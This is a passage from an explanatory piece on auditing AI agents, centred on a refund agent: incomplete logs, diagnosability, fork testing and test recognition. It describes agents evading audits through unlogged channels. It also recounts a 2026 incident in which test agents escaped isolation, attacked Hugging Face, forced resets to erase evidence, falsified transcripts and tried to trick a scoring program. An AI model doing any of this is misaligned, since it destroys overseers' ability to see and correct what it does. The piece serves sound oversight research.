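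Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey by Ding and colleagues had a rollback mechanism, and none tested whether an agent could reverse the effects of its tools after its authority had lapsed. The refund agent could easily need to reverse an action this late, since a mistake may be discovered weeks after the permission it acted under has expired.

### One refund from request to settlement

Asking a provider to cancel a payment doesn't prove that the payment was stopped, because the provider may pay before it processes the cancellation. Casheekar and Tangirala treat an operation as cancelled only when the service confirms that it can no longer take effect.

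The table follows refund 1042, for £120, under these simplifying assumptions: every payment goes through the outbox, each request has a single-use identifier, and the company can ask the provider for a payment's status. At 10:40 the company discovers that the customer never returned the goods and tries to cancel the refund.

| Time | Evidence | What the auditor can state |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The request is in the outbox | The company has not sent the refund and can still stop it |
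| 10:02 | The harness has sent the request and received no reply | The company has sent the request. Whether the provider has received it is unknown |
| 10:03 | The provider replies "accepted" | The provider has accepted the request. Whether it will pay is unresolved |
| 10:30 | The provider reports the payment as pending | The payment was pending when the provider checked. It may have changed since |
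| 10:40 | The company has asked the provider to cancel | The company has requested cancellation. The provider may still pay |
| 10:45, if the cancellation succeeds | The provider confirms that it has cancelled the request and can no longer pay it | The customer will receive no money from this request |
| 10:45, if the cancellation comes too late | The provider reports that it has already paid | The provider has paid £120, and the company can't reverse the payment alone |

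If the harness loses contact at 10:02, it can resend the request with the same identifier without risking a second payment. Resending it with a new identifier would create another open effect, and the auditor would have to follow both.

An auditor can reach a final verdict on some questions long before the payment is final. If the log shows that a manager's approval led to the request, the auditor can confirm by 10:02 that the agent had approval before making it, whether or not the provider ever pays. If the agent sent the request without approval, it broke the rule at 10:02. A successful cancellation at 10:45 would save the £120 but wouldn't change that verdict.

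## What can be concluded when part of the system is hidden?

Suppose the refund agent's log for Tuesday contains a manager's approval of a £120 refund, a call to the payment tool and the provider's confirmation. At least two histories could have left this log:

| History | What the agent did | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| A | Received approval and paid £120 | Approval, payment call, confirmation |
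| B | Did the same, then used a browser that the harness doesn't log to pay another customer £80 without approval | Approval, payment call, confirmation |

The claim "the agent made no unapproved payment" is true in history A and false in history B. An auditor who has only the log would give the same answer in both cases, so an answer of yes or no would be wrong in one of them. But the auditor can report that the agent made at least one approved payment, because that is true in both.

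An auditor can justify a conclusion only if it holds in every possible history of the system that would have produced the same observations. The "possibly" and "definitely" answers described earlier apply this rule when the order of recorded events is uncertain. This section applies it when some events are missing from the record.

A cleverer auditor would face the same limit. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a paper on checking the notes in an agent's long-term memory, considers two notes that look the same to a verifier and have the same evidence, although only one is justified. Any verifier that relies only on those inputs must give both notes the same score.

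To tell histories A and B apart, the auditor needs either another observation or a reason to rule one of them out. The provider's list of payments would show whether the £80 was paid. Or the company might show that the browser had no login for the provider's website. The verdict would then depend on that being true, so the auditor should state it as an assumption.

Sometimes the auditor has to combine records. To confirm that a manager approved a payment the agent made, for example, the auditor needs both the provider's list of payments and the approvals database, because neither shows both the payment and the approval. *Memory Is a Derivation* proves that a verifier will reject some claims that the evidence jointly supports if it scores each piece of evidence separately and accepts a claim only when one score is high enough.

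A missing entry is weak evidence unless the auditor knows that the record is complete. For example, *DRNOISE* (2026), a test of AI research agents that face misleading evidence, notes that a shipment's absence from an excerpt of a record doesn't prove that there was no shipment. The paper also shows that once accurate records establish a conclusion, further consistent facts cannot overturn it, because they can only reduce the number of possible histories.

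### Will a hidden fault ever show?

In 1995, Meera Sampath and colleagues formally defined when an observer can detect a hidden fault. A system is diagnosable if there is some number *n* such that, once *n* events have followed any fault, every history with the same observations contains a fault of that kind. The observer can then be certain that a fault of that kind happened.

Suppose the provider sends the company a complete list of payments every night. A hidden £80 payment will show up in the next list, so the system is diagnosable for this fault as long as the number of events in a day is limited. Without the list, the agent could continue for years with a log that looks the same as an accurate one. A nightly balance might not reveal the payment, because an unlogged receipt of £80 could cancel it out.

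In a diagnosable system, an auditor can also clear the agent of earlier faults. If Tuesday's complete list contains only approved payments, the agent made no unapproved payment on Tuesday, even if Wednesday is still uncertain. The auditor always lags behind the agent by a known amount.

Engineers can test for diagnosability before deployment if they have a finite-state model of the system. Nobody can list every state of a language model, but a company could list the components that can send a payment and the records each one leaves. If the company leaves the browser off the list, the test may wrongly indicate that every unapproved payment would be detected.

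### True, false or inconclusive

An auditor also doesn't know what a running agent will do later. In 2011, Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart published a method for runtime verification, which means monitoring a program as it runs. Their monitor returns "true" if the claim being checked holds however the program continues, "false" if it fails however the program continues, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

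| Claim about an agent that keeps running | Can a finite, complete record confirm it? | Can the record refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never pays without approval | No, because it could do so tomorrow | Yes, with one unapproved payment |
| The agent will use the new refund form at least once | Yes, once it has done so | No |
| The agent answers every customer eventually | No, because more customers may write | No, because a late answer still counts |
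| The agent answers every customer within two working days | No | Yes, with one missed deadline |
| The agent made no unapproved payment before noon on Friday | Yes, after noon on Friday | Yes |

No finite record can confirm that an agent will never break a rule. A claim with an end date, like the one in the last row, can be confirmed, but only if the record is complete. If the agent can make payments through the unlogged browser, auditors may never be able to settle the claim about Friday.

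Missing log fields also limit what an audit can conclude. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through an automatic monitor. The logs rarely contained approvals and never timestamps, so the monitor could do little more than flag risky types of action when a rule depended on earlier events.

### What is hidden in an agent

| Hidden part | Two histories that can look the same | What could separate them |
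|---|---|---|
| The model's state on its provider's servers | The model used only the text in the request, or leftover data from an abandoned conversation also affected its reply | The provider's records of the model version and cache |
| Unlogged channels | Two agents reached the same plan independently, or they exchanged notes through a shared service | The shared service's records |
| Outside services | The payment request never arrived, or the provider paid and its confirmation was lost | The provider's payment records |
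| Other companies' agents | A supplier's agent chose its price alone, or it first learned the purchasing agent's budget from someone else | The supplier's logs, if it agrees to share them |
| The model's reasoning | The refund rule led the model to refuse a refund, or something else did and the model cited the rule afterwards | Tests that change one possible reason at a time |

An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence, especially if it includes a plan that the agent then carries out. But the reasoning is also model output, and it may not describe what produced the decision. If an agent writes "the customer is outside the refund period" and then refuses a refund, an auditor can be sure that the agent wrote this, but less sure that this was why it refused.

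### When a log loses events

Suppose a log loses each event independently with probability 2%. A refund with three events (a request, an approval and a payment) then has a complete record with probability 0.98³, or about 94%. For a case with 30 events, the probability falls to about 55%.

Losing even a small share of log entries can produce many false alarms. Suppose the agent pays 1,000 refunds, ten of them without approval, and the log loses 2% of its entries at random. On average, the log will contain about 9.8 of the unapproved payments and about 19.4 approved payments whose approvals are missing. Only about a third of the apparent violations are real, so the auditor should check the approvals database before accusing anyone.

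These calculations fail if the losses depend on what the agent does. Suppose the log again loses about 2% of events, but the lost events are all those from 20 refunds the agent made through the unlogged browser. The other 980 refunds have complete records, so the log looks more complete than it did with random losses. But if the 20 missing refunds include all ten unapproved ones, the auditor will find no violations.

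Losses like these could be accidental, for instance if logging fails whenever the agent makes many calls at once. An attacker can also cause them. Shah and Kathrotia list steering the agent towards an unlogged channel and overflowing a log's temporary storage as possible attacks, and leave unlogged channels as an open problem. An auditor therefore needs to know which events a log tends to lose, as well as how many.

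### Putting limits on what is missing

When some cases remain unresolved, an auditor can report a range instead of guessing. *AgentEval* (2026) gives a simple formula for this. If an auditor examines *N* cases, of which *n*₊ meet the standard and *n*? are unresolved, the proportion that meet it lies between

*n*₊ / *N* and (*n*₊ + *n*?) / *N*

If 180 of 200 refunds had approval, six did not and 14 are unresolved, the approval rate is between 90% and 97%, assuming the auditor classified the 186 resolved refunds correctly. The range may be narrower if the unresolved cases are connected. For example, if the manager could have approved at most five of the 14, the upper limit would be 92.5%.

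This range differs from the margin of error in a survey because sampling more refunds of the same kind wouldn't resolve these 14. The auditor needs better evidence about the 14 themselves.

The range also covers only the refunds the auditor knows about. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), which proposes a way to document agent tests, separates two questions:

- Sufficiency: can somebody calculate the result correctly from the evidence kept?
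- Coverage: are these all the records, or only a favourable selection?

If the provider's list shows ten more refunds, with no record of whether they had approval, the range widens to between 86% and 97%.

An auditor can also narrow down what might have happened by looking at what the agent had the power to do. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's actions against the authority it was given. When one agent delegates work to another, the second can have no more authority than the first. Tallam claims that even when some of the system's records are missing, the auditor can use the rest to put reliable bounds on what the agent did.

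Suppose a payment credential allows £500 a day and the log for a day shows payments of £420. At most another £80 could have gone out through that credential. This limit would be useful to an auditor, but it fails if the agent can find another credential. Tallam argues for the system's guarantees without formally proving them. The tests covered its policy software, but there has been no full test with live agents.

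Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose allowing an action only if

S(x) ≥ B̂(x) + ε

Here S(x) is an estimate of how well the agent can carry out action *x*, B̂(x) is an estimated upper limit on unobserved risk, and ε is a safety margin. The estimate of unobserved risk has three parts: changes in the agent's behaviour, unequal treatment of groups, and danger that appears only in a sequence of actions. For example, five $4,800 transfers to the same recipient might be fraud even if each looks normal.

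The method gives an auditor less than its name suggests. "Unobserved" here mostly means invisible in a single action. The software estimates all three parts from behaviour it can observe, so a payment through an unlogged browser might not change any of them. Marín and Chaudhary call the rule a design principle rather than a theorem, and they leave measuring how well it works to later research.

### What more evidence buys

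If an auditor misses a fault, the record may have contained too little information, or the auditor's method may have been too weak. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing methods before a run, with only the agent's configuration; during it, with the record so far; and afterwards, with the full record. The tests used 1,187 configurations and 1,162 recorded runs.

| Evidence | Question | Selected result |
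|---|---|---|
| Configuration only | Does the agent have tools or permissions it doesn't need? | F1 of 0.695 for a language model, against 0.601 for flagging everything |
| First quarter of a coding run | Will the run fail? | AUC of 0.742 for one method |
| Full coding run | Did the run fail? | AUC of 0.804 for the same method |
| Full record of a failed run | Which step caused the failure? | The best model on the main test named the right step in 45% of runs |

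F1 combines missed problems and false alarms in one score, where 1 is perfect. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen failed run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. The stages cover different questions and use different measures, so their scores aren't comparable. Only the two coding rows have the same runs, labels and measure but different amounts of evidence.

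Even that comparison overstates what an auditor could do live, because nobody knows during a run when a quarter of it has passed. Failed coding runs also tended to be shorter, and a method that used only the size of the run scored 0.794 at the same stage. On simulated customer-service tasks, which most closely match the refund agent, no method reached 0.70 at any point, even with the full record.

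Even more capable models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, identified the faulty step in only 45% to 50% of failed runs in separate tests. But in the main test, Zhao and colleagues cut each step to 1,500 characters, so missing text may account for some of the errors made by the models in that test.

Auditors can also get more evidence by recording the agent through more than one channel. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, studied coding agents that do more than the user asked, such as deleting the only copy of some passwords while tidying a folder. They recorded the commands each agent ran on the command line, but the agents can also read and edit files with built-in tools that don't use the command line. So the researchers also recorded each agent's own event stream and compared the files before and after each run.

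How much a second recording channel helps depends on whether it misses the same events as the first. If each independently misses 2% of events, both miss only 0.04%. But if neither records the browser, both miss the hidden £80 payment. The auditor also may not check every action that is recorded. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that their rules for judging the runs cover only actions that pass through the command-line recorder, although the event streams capture others.

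The evaluation covered about 7,500 tests with four agent products. A person reviewed a sample of 50 and found no violations that the rules had missed. But about a quarter of the violations the rules reported were false alarms, all in one type of scenario. In that scenario, the record of the files after the run was empty. This trivially met a rule's condition for a violation, so the program reported one when the evidence was only missing.

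### The investigations of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they found ways to communicate and reach the internet. Some then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main investigations show how much investigators can learn from large, incomplete records. However, the agents weren't serving customers, and the investigations weren't live audits because they took place after OpenAI had stopped the test.

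OpenAI published a technical report in August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same month, after two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days working at OpenAI. Hugging Face had already published its findings.

| Investigator | Main records | What it reconstructed | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
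| Hugging Face | Logs from its own systems | About 17,600 actions by the intruder | At first, whose model was responsible. Later, why the agents did it |
| OpenAI | Records of the test environment, files the agents had stored elsewhere, information from Hugging Face | The sequence of the attack, including code run on 41 Hugging Face servers | Whether some of the agents' other actions had effects that left no evidence |
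| METR | 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts | About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack | What happened in missing or falsified parts of the transcripts |

According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), Hugging Face said the model was "still not known" when it disclosed the attack on 16 July. Its logs showed the intruder's actions, but an agent from another company could have left similar traces.

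OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, and had also seen the same outside account and the address of an OpenAI server. Together, the two companies' records ruled out explanations that Hugging Face's logs had left open.

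OpenAI had some evidence in its records much earlier, but nobody had drawn the right conclusion from it. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to agents using a software store as a message board, and advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, another team found that agents had gained administrator access to that store. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents did not recognise the importance of the message board at the time.

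OpenAI words several of its findings carefully. For example, it confirmed that agents had replaced a trusted piece of software in a cache, but "found no evidence" that any other program had run the replacement. How reassuring this is depends on whether the logs would have recorded every such run.

METR's first set of transcripts may have missed agents that used the board without attacking anyone, because OpenAI had chosen about 285 of the transcripts by searching for signs of the attack. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had interacted with the main board. Some of these transcripts were also in the first set.

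METR then tested how complete its records were by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the action that had written each one. From this, it estimated that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so METR had records of slightly more than 90% of that activity.

This is a good check for auditors to copy because it compares two separate records. But a sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of several percentage points, and the check doesn't cover messages that agents sent elsewhere. METR found some of these and judged from the transcripts that they were a small minority.

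The missing parts of the record weren't a random sample. Some transcripts lost recent entries when the agent's computing environment reset, and some agents tried to cause resets to remove evidence. METR found no case where this worked before 13 July, but a successful attempt could have erased its own record. Messages on the shared board survived resets and showed many failed attempts, which made METR fairly confident that none had succeeded.

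In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, some of the surviving entries were false because agents had made the record show one command while a different one ran. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests. It couldn't rule out more skilful falsification, which might leave a transcript that looked exactly like an honest one. METR considers this unlikely because it would expect to have seen some attempts of intermediate quality. That argument is reasonable, but a second record of what the agents ran would be stronger evidence.

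There were also too many transcripts for people to read in the time available, so METR relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. One of these agents at first missed a large amount of data. About 5% of the agents in the attack had used the same model. METR noticed no deliberate deception by its own agents but couldn't rule it out. More complete transcripts would not have removed this doubt, because METR would still have needed agents to read them.

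The UK AI Security Institute incident described earlier, in which agents used files left by an earlier run, involved a different gap. A log of a later run could show that an agent had read a file, but not necessarily who wrote it or why. To find out, an investigator would also need records from the earlier run.

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack agree on who carried it out, but they differ on why. *Deviant Machines* summarises their explanations:

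- Hugging Face thought that the agent had expected to find the test's answers on its servers.
- METR found that agents mostly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it.
- OpenAI reported that most agents already had the right answer, but wrongly believed that they also had to show they had found it by the intended method.

Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers, but a search for answers can look much like a search for information about the scoring program there. METR and OpenAI could also read what the agents had written about their aims, so METR's and OpenAI's explanations are better supported. Those explanations still depend on how well the written reasons match what drove the agents.

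Recreating the events can show that an explanation is plausible. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), researchers ran 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in separate environments and withheld from 35 of them a key they needed to finish their task. Eleven of those 35 posted requests for the key on an unassigned message board. The first request came 62 seconds after the test began. This supports the view that an impossible task can lead agents to seek help through an unintended channel, but it can't establish what motivated OpenAI's agents in July.

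## What does testing a copy of the agent show about the original?

An auditor can learn from the logs how the refund agent responded to real customers, but not what it would do if a customer sent it a forged approval from a manager. Sending a forgery to the live agent might cost the company £120. Instead, the auditor can start a copy of the agent (a fork) from a recorded state, send it the forgery and see whether it pays the refund, while the original keeps serving customers.

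A fork makes new model calls, whereas a replay reuses recorded outputs, so a fork may do something the original never did. The auditor needs to run many forks to estimate how often the agent would do it.

### How to run a fork test

1. Choose a recorded state, such as the refund agent's state at 10:00 on Tuesday, and load it on a separate machine.
2. Replace outside services with programs that return recorded or simulated replies, and remove any working login credentials, so that the fork can't pay or email anyone.
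3. Present the situation, here an email containing the forged approval.
4. Let the fork work up to a fixed limit, then start again from a fresh copy, as many times as the budget allows.
5. Score every run by a rule chosen in advance, such as whether the fork sent a payment request.

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) used forks to find where coding agents go wrong. For each tested step *t* of a failed run, they estimated V(hₜ), the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from its history hₜ with its remaining steps.

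The researchers rebuilt each state by repeating the recorded commands in a fresh, isolated environment. After every step, they compared the output and the changed files with the record, and they dropped the run if anything differed. Of 94 runs, 70 matched the record throughout. They then started at least eight forks at regular points along each run in which the agent had failed its task, and added more where the success rate fell. Their main test used 15,576 forks for 47 failed runs, or about 331 per run.

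Four language models had also read these runs and marked the step where they thought each run went wrong. The researchers tested 95 of these steps, running at least 16 forks from just before each step and 16 from just after it. For 64 of the steps, the forks from after the supposed mistake succeeded at least as often as those from before it. With so few forks, the test could have missed a small drop in the success rate, but the result suggests that auditors who look for the decisive mistake by reading a transcript may pick the wrong step.

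### Reading the record and re-running the work

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system with separate audit agents that can read the system's checkpoints, code and logs, repeat an analysis, or start a new one from an earlier state.

To test how well audit agents find evidence in the record, the researchers took 50 claims from a project and altered 25 to make the results look better. An audit agent identified the altered claims with an F1 of 0.965 when it had the full record and 0.268 when it had only the report. In a small study, four human reviewers who could question an audit agent found an average of 3.5 planted errors in an hour, while four who had only the paper and the code found 0.25.

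These tests don't measure how much re-running adds, but one of the system's genetics projects gives an example. The system had found that certain genes were unusually likely to be suitable drug targets. An audit agent repeated the analysis and adjusted for how much scientists had already studied each gene. The pattern weakened, and only the link with small-molecule drugs held. A careful reader might have noticed that the original analysis lacked this adjustment, but not what difference it made.

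In another project, an audit agent used the record to trace suspicious predictions to a forbidden download of test data. The researchers restored the checkpoint from the end of the round before the download and continued from there with stricter controls. Later audits found no further access to the test data.

Forks can also test one change at a time. *TraceGraph* (2026) describes software that copies a coding agent's files and conversation when the agent seems to be stuck. The software then continues from that state in three ways: with no change, with more randomness in the model's output, and with a note to reread the evidence. Since the starting state is the same, any difference in the results comes from the change or from chance.

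This method could help with the refund decision described earlier, where the harness's summary of the conversation was missing. An auditor could write some summaries that include the approval rule and some that omit it, then run forks with each. Suppose the forks pay without approval in 2% of runs with the rule and 90% of runs without it. An unapproved payment is then 45 times as likely when the summary omits the rule. This would be strong, though not conclusive, evidence that the missing summary omitted the rule, unless summaries hardly ever do.

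### Rebuilding what the agent could see

The records a fork can read must date from the same moment as its conversation. Removing newer records isn't enough, because older ones may have changed since then.

*What Could the Agent See at 19:05?* (Sahu and Arora, 2026) describes a system built at Microsoft for this problem. In the paper's example, a payments service develops a fault at 18:42. The engineer in charge asks an AI agent for a status update at 19:05, and engineers resolve the fault at 20:55.

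| Field in the incident record | At 19:05 | In the final record |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Acknowledged | Resolved |
| Timeline | 3 entries | 10 entries |
| Cause | None yet | Full explanation |
| Time resolved | Empty | 20:55 |

An agent that answers "acknowledged" is right, but a test based on the final record would mark it wrong.

To rebuild each record, the system first uses ordinary code to remove everything dated after 19:05 and empty any field that depends on it, such as the length of an incident that was still open at that time. A language model then fills in values that can't be worked out from the dates, such as the earlier status, and rewords descriptions that mention later events. The system also hides records that the person asking had no permission to see. It prepares the data in advance for the time of each event, so repeated tests use identical data.

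The organisation in these tests is invented. Language models generate its staff, messages and incidents from real material such as interview notes and support tickets, so the system has the full history from the start. Real company records would be harder to restore to an earlier state, since some edits may be undated. Sahu and Arora give no accuracy figures and say that checking whether a reconstruction is faithful to the past remains an open problem. If a database keeps a full log of changes, an auditor can look up the earlier status instead of having a model infer it.

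### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose the auditor runs 300 forks from the 10:00 state, and none of them pays on the forged approval. If the true failure rate from that state is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If the failure rate *p* were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be about 4.9%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For *n* clean runs, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. A single failure in 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6% and show that the agent can fall for the forgery, at least with these simulated services.

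A clean result does not rule out significant failures. An agent that pays on one forgery in 200 would still pass this test about 22% of the time.

The limit also covers only that state and that email. The approval rule may have been in the model's input at 10:00, but the harness may have removed it by 15:00 when compressing the input. To make a claim about last month's refunds, the auditor could pick 300 states at random from the month's cases and run one fork from each. If none fails, the average failure rate for the month is below about 1%, again with 95% confidence. But the average can be that low even if the agent always pays in a small group of cases. If that group makes up 0.5% of the cases, the auditor again has a 22% chance of seeing no failures.

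Thirty forks from each of ten states also make 300 runs, but they are weaker evidence about the month. Forks from one state share a conversation, files and memory notes, so they aren't independent, like the refunds described earlier that relied on one mistaken note. Statisticians estimate how many independent runs such a sample is worth with the formula

effective number of runs = *km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

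where *k* is the number of states, *m* is the number of forks from each, and ρ is the correlation between the results of forks from the same state. If ρ is 0.1, the 300 runs are worth about 77, and the limit rises to about 4%. If the state fully determines the result, ρ is 1 and the auditor has only ten independent results, so the limit is about 26%. When no run fails, the results give no estimate of ρ, so the auditor has to assume a value or take it from other tests.

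Results from repeated attempts at the same task can be strongly correlated. Shen and colleagues' agent attempted each of 150 tasks eight times, succeeding every time on 77 tasks and failing every time on 28. The researchers allowed for this correlation when they estimated how often the judges' labels missed the cause of a failure. Their estimate was 81%. Treating every label as independent gave a range of 75% to 87%, and grouping the labels by task widened it to 70% to 92%.

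For the same reason, 300 forks of one company's agent are poor evidence of how the agent would behave at another company. The forks all share the first company's instructions, history and software settings.

### Choosing which states to test

Random sampling uses most test runs on ordinary cases. In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, Li, Bi and Ding (2026) propose a method, CAD, that directs extra test runs, or probes, to situations that an agent will meet often but that existing logs rarely cover. They designed it for an agent that a company hasn't deployed yet, so the logs come from an older version or from people doing the same job.

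Let *d* be the share of its time that the new agent would spend in each combination of situation and action, and *q* the share of that combination in the logs and probes together. CAD tries to minimise

Ψ = sum of *d*² / *q* over all combinations

Ψ equals 1 when the evidence matches the agent's future work exactly, and it grows without limit if the evidence omits something the agent will do. Under certain conditions, the estimate's average squared error is at most a constant times Ψ/*n*, where *n* is the total number of runs.

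In a simplified example without actions, the agent handles two kinds of refund, ordinary and disputed. Disputed refunds will be 20% of its future work but are only 2 of the 100 cases in the logs, so Ψ is about 2.65. Adding 20 probes in the same proportions as the future work, 16 ordinary and 4 disputed, reduces Ψ to about 1.47. Using all 20 on disputed refunds reduces it to almost exactly 1.

CAD doesn't know the true shares, so it works in rounds:

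1. It estimates from the data so far what tends to follow each action, and hence how often the new agent would meet each combination.
2. It finds the plan for the next probes that makes Ψ smallest, among plans the environment allows.
3. It runs those probes, adds the results to the data and repeats the process, usually for three rounds.
4. It estimates the agent's average score from all the runs, giving more weight to combinations that the data under-represent.

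Li and colleagues first tested CAD on a small grid where an agent must get around a wall. The agent's true score was 3.016. With 100 logged runs and no probes, the average squared error was 8.812, so estimates were typically off by about 3, about as much as the score itself.

| Probes added to 100 logged runs | Random actions | Running the new agent itself | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.494 | 0.744 | 0.085 |
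| 20 | 7.411 | 0.062 | 0.040 |
| 200 | 0.431 | 0.006 | 0.004 |

The advantage was greatest when probes were few. In a driving simulator based on traffic recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, 20 probes chosen by CAD halved the typical error of estimates from 1,000 logged runs. Simply running the new driving agent did better than CAD in one of the seven settings tested.

None of these agents was a language model. CAD needs a manageable set of situations and the probability that the agent will choose each action, and an auditor has neither for the refund agent. CAD also estimates average performance, so it isn't designed to find rare disasters. An auditor can still apply the same principle by taking more forks from disputed refunds and giving each of those forks less weight in the average. Forks make this easier because they can start in the chosen situation, while a CAD probe has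 to reach it step by step.

### Checking that the test happened as planned

A fork may fail a test because the test is flawed. Suppose the auditor wants to see whether the refund agent notices when the refund limit falls while the agent is working. If the limit falls before the agent first reads it, the agent never has an outdated value, so the run can't show whether it would notice the change.

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for catching such mistakes. Before any agent runs, the framework uses scripts to check that the change happens once, at the right moment, and affects nothing else. It also checks that the task is still possible afterwards and that the scoring program can tell right results from wrong ones. After each run, it checks whether the test was valid before determining whether the agent succeeded. Separate code then recomputes the verdict from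 the saved evidence.

The researchers used it to test agents in software where a value changed after the agent had seen it:

| Task and model | What the agent saw before confirming | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic booking, Claude Opus 5 | Nothing extra | 0 of 16 |
| Clinic booking, Claude Opus 5 | A reminder to check the original page | 2 of 16 |
| Clinic booking, Claude Opus 5 | The new location | 15 of 16 |
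| Insurance claim, Claude Opus 5 | Nothing extra | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance claim, Claude Sonnet 5 | Nothing extra | 1 of 10 |
| Insurance claim, Claude Sonnet 5 | The current policy | 9 of 10 |

Without extra help, Opus 5 failed every clinic task and passed every insurance task. An auditor who tested only the insurance software would have badly misjudged its performance on the clinic tasks. The numbers are small, and Sonnet 5's improvement was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

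EnvOS's checks can miss errors. In tests where people or programs corrupted the saved evidence, EnvOS accepted none of the 26 corrupted runs in one set, but it caught only 25 of 39 in a set created outside the project. Simple log checks caught four of those 39. EnvOS starts its tasks from scratch in an invented workplace, but an auditor could apply the same checks to forks.

### Re-running real conversations

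Developers have tried a simpler form of forking on a much larger scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations between ChatGPT users and an existing OpenAI model, with identifying details removed. They cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply, which another model graded for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

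The researchers could compare these forecasts with what the new model did after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the main forecasts before looking at the real figures, though the method included an improvement made after the model's release. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the forecasts usually got the direction right. In the 13 cases where a comparison was possible, they were right in 12, while forecasts from deliberately difficult prompts were right in 7.

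Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. The method beat a simple baseline, which assumed no change from the previous model, in only 11 of 20 categories, and it was no better overall on the researchers' main measure. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high.

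To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 re-run its own conversations and compared the results with its real behaviour. The model and the kind of conversation were the same, so any difference had to come from the test environment. That difference was the main cause of the largest errors. Without it, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

An auditor of the refund agent can run the same control. Suppose the original skipped a required check in 3% of last month's cases, but forks started from those cases skip it in only 0.2%. The forks then make the agent look more reliable than it was, and the auditor shouldn't trust their results for new situations until the cause of the difference is clear.

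This kind of audit needs real conversations. OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog that outside evaluators generally can't get them, because they are private. Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

### When the copy differs from the original

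A single reply in a chat needs few outside services, but an agent may make hundreds of tool calls. For agents, Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave it the original session, the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. They then gave another model a real and a simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator had none of these aids, the rate was 11.6%.

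Realistic replies may still be wrong. A simulated payment provider could report "paid" where the real one would have rejected the request, and the fork would then continue in a way that the original could not have. Recorded replies avoid this problem only while the fork makes the same requests as the original. For the forged approval, the auditor can score the fork when it sends the payment request, so the provider's reply doesn't affect the score.

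The fork may also run on a different model, if the company hosting the model has changed it since the snapshot. Requesting a fixed version helps, where the host offers one, but behaviour can shift even within one deployment. Williams and colleagues found that a typical category of misbehaviour varied more during a deployment than between one model and the next, though changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this. A test result from March is therefore weak evidence of how the agent behaves in June.

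By the time the auditor has finished 300 forks from the 10:00 state, the live agent may have read new emails and saved new notes. Even one step can matter a great deal; in some of Shen and colleagues' failed runs, a single step accounted for at least half of the agent's lost chance of success. The auditor should therefore state that the finding applies to the agent as of 10:00, and start new forks from later snapshots.

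Finally, a checkpoint may omit something that affects the agent's behaviour, such as a running program or a model server's cache. Shen and colleagues' replay check catches many of these gaps, but excluding runs that fail the check makes the sample less representative. The runs they excluded contained output that changed every time. A refund agent that reads live balances and the current time would probably fail the check more often than a coding agent, so the auditor would know least about cases that rely heavily on the outside world.

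### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

If a model recognises a test, it may behave better than it would at work, and no number of clean runs would correct for that. Williams and colleagues measured recognition in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

| Measure | Real use | Re-run conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, calls the conversation a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
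| The model's reasoning mentions being tested for bad behaviour | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8%, in tests of this kind |
| The model's reasoning discusses how its work is overseen or scored | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

Starting from real work clearly helped. The separate copy seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer as "solution.py", and real conversations rarely contain these.

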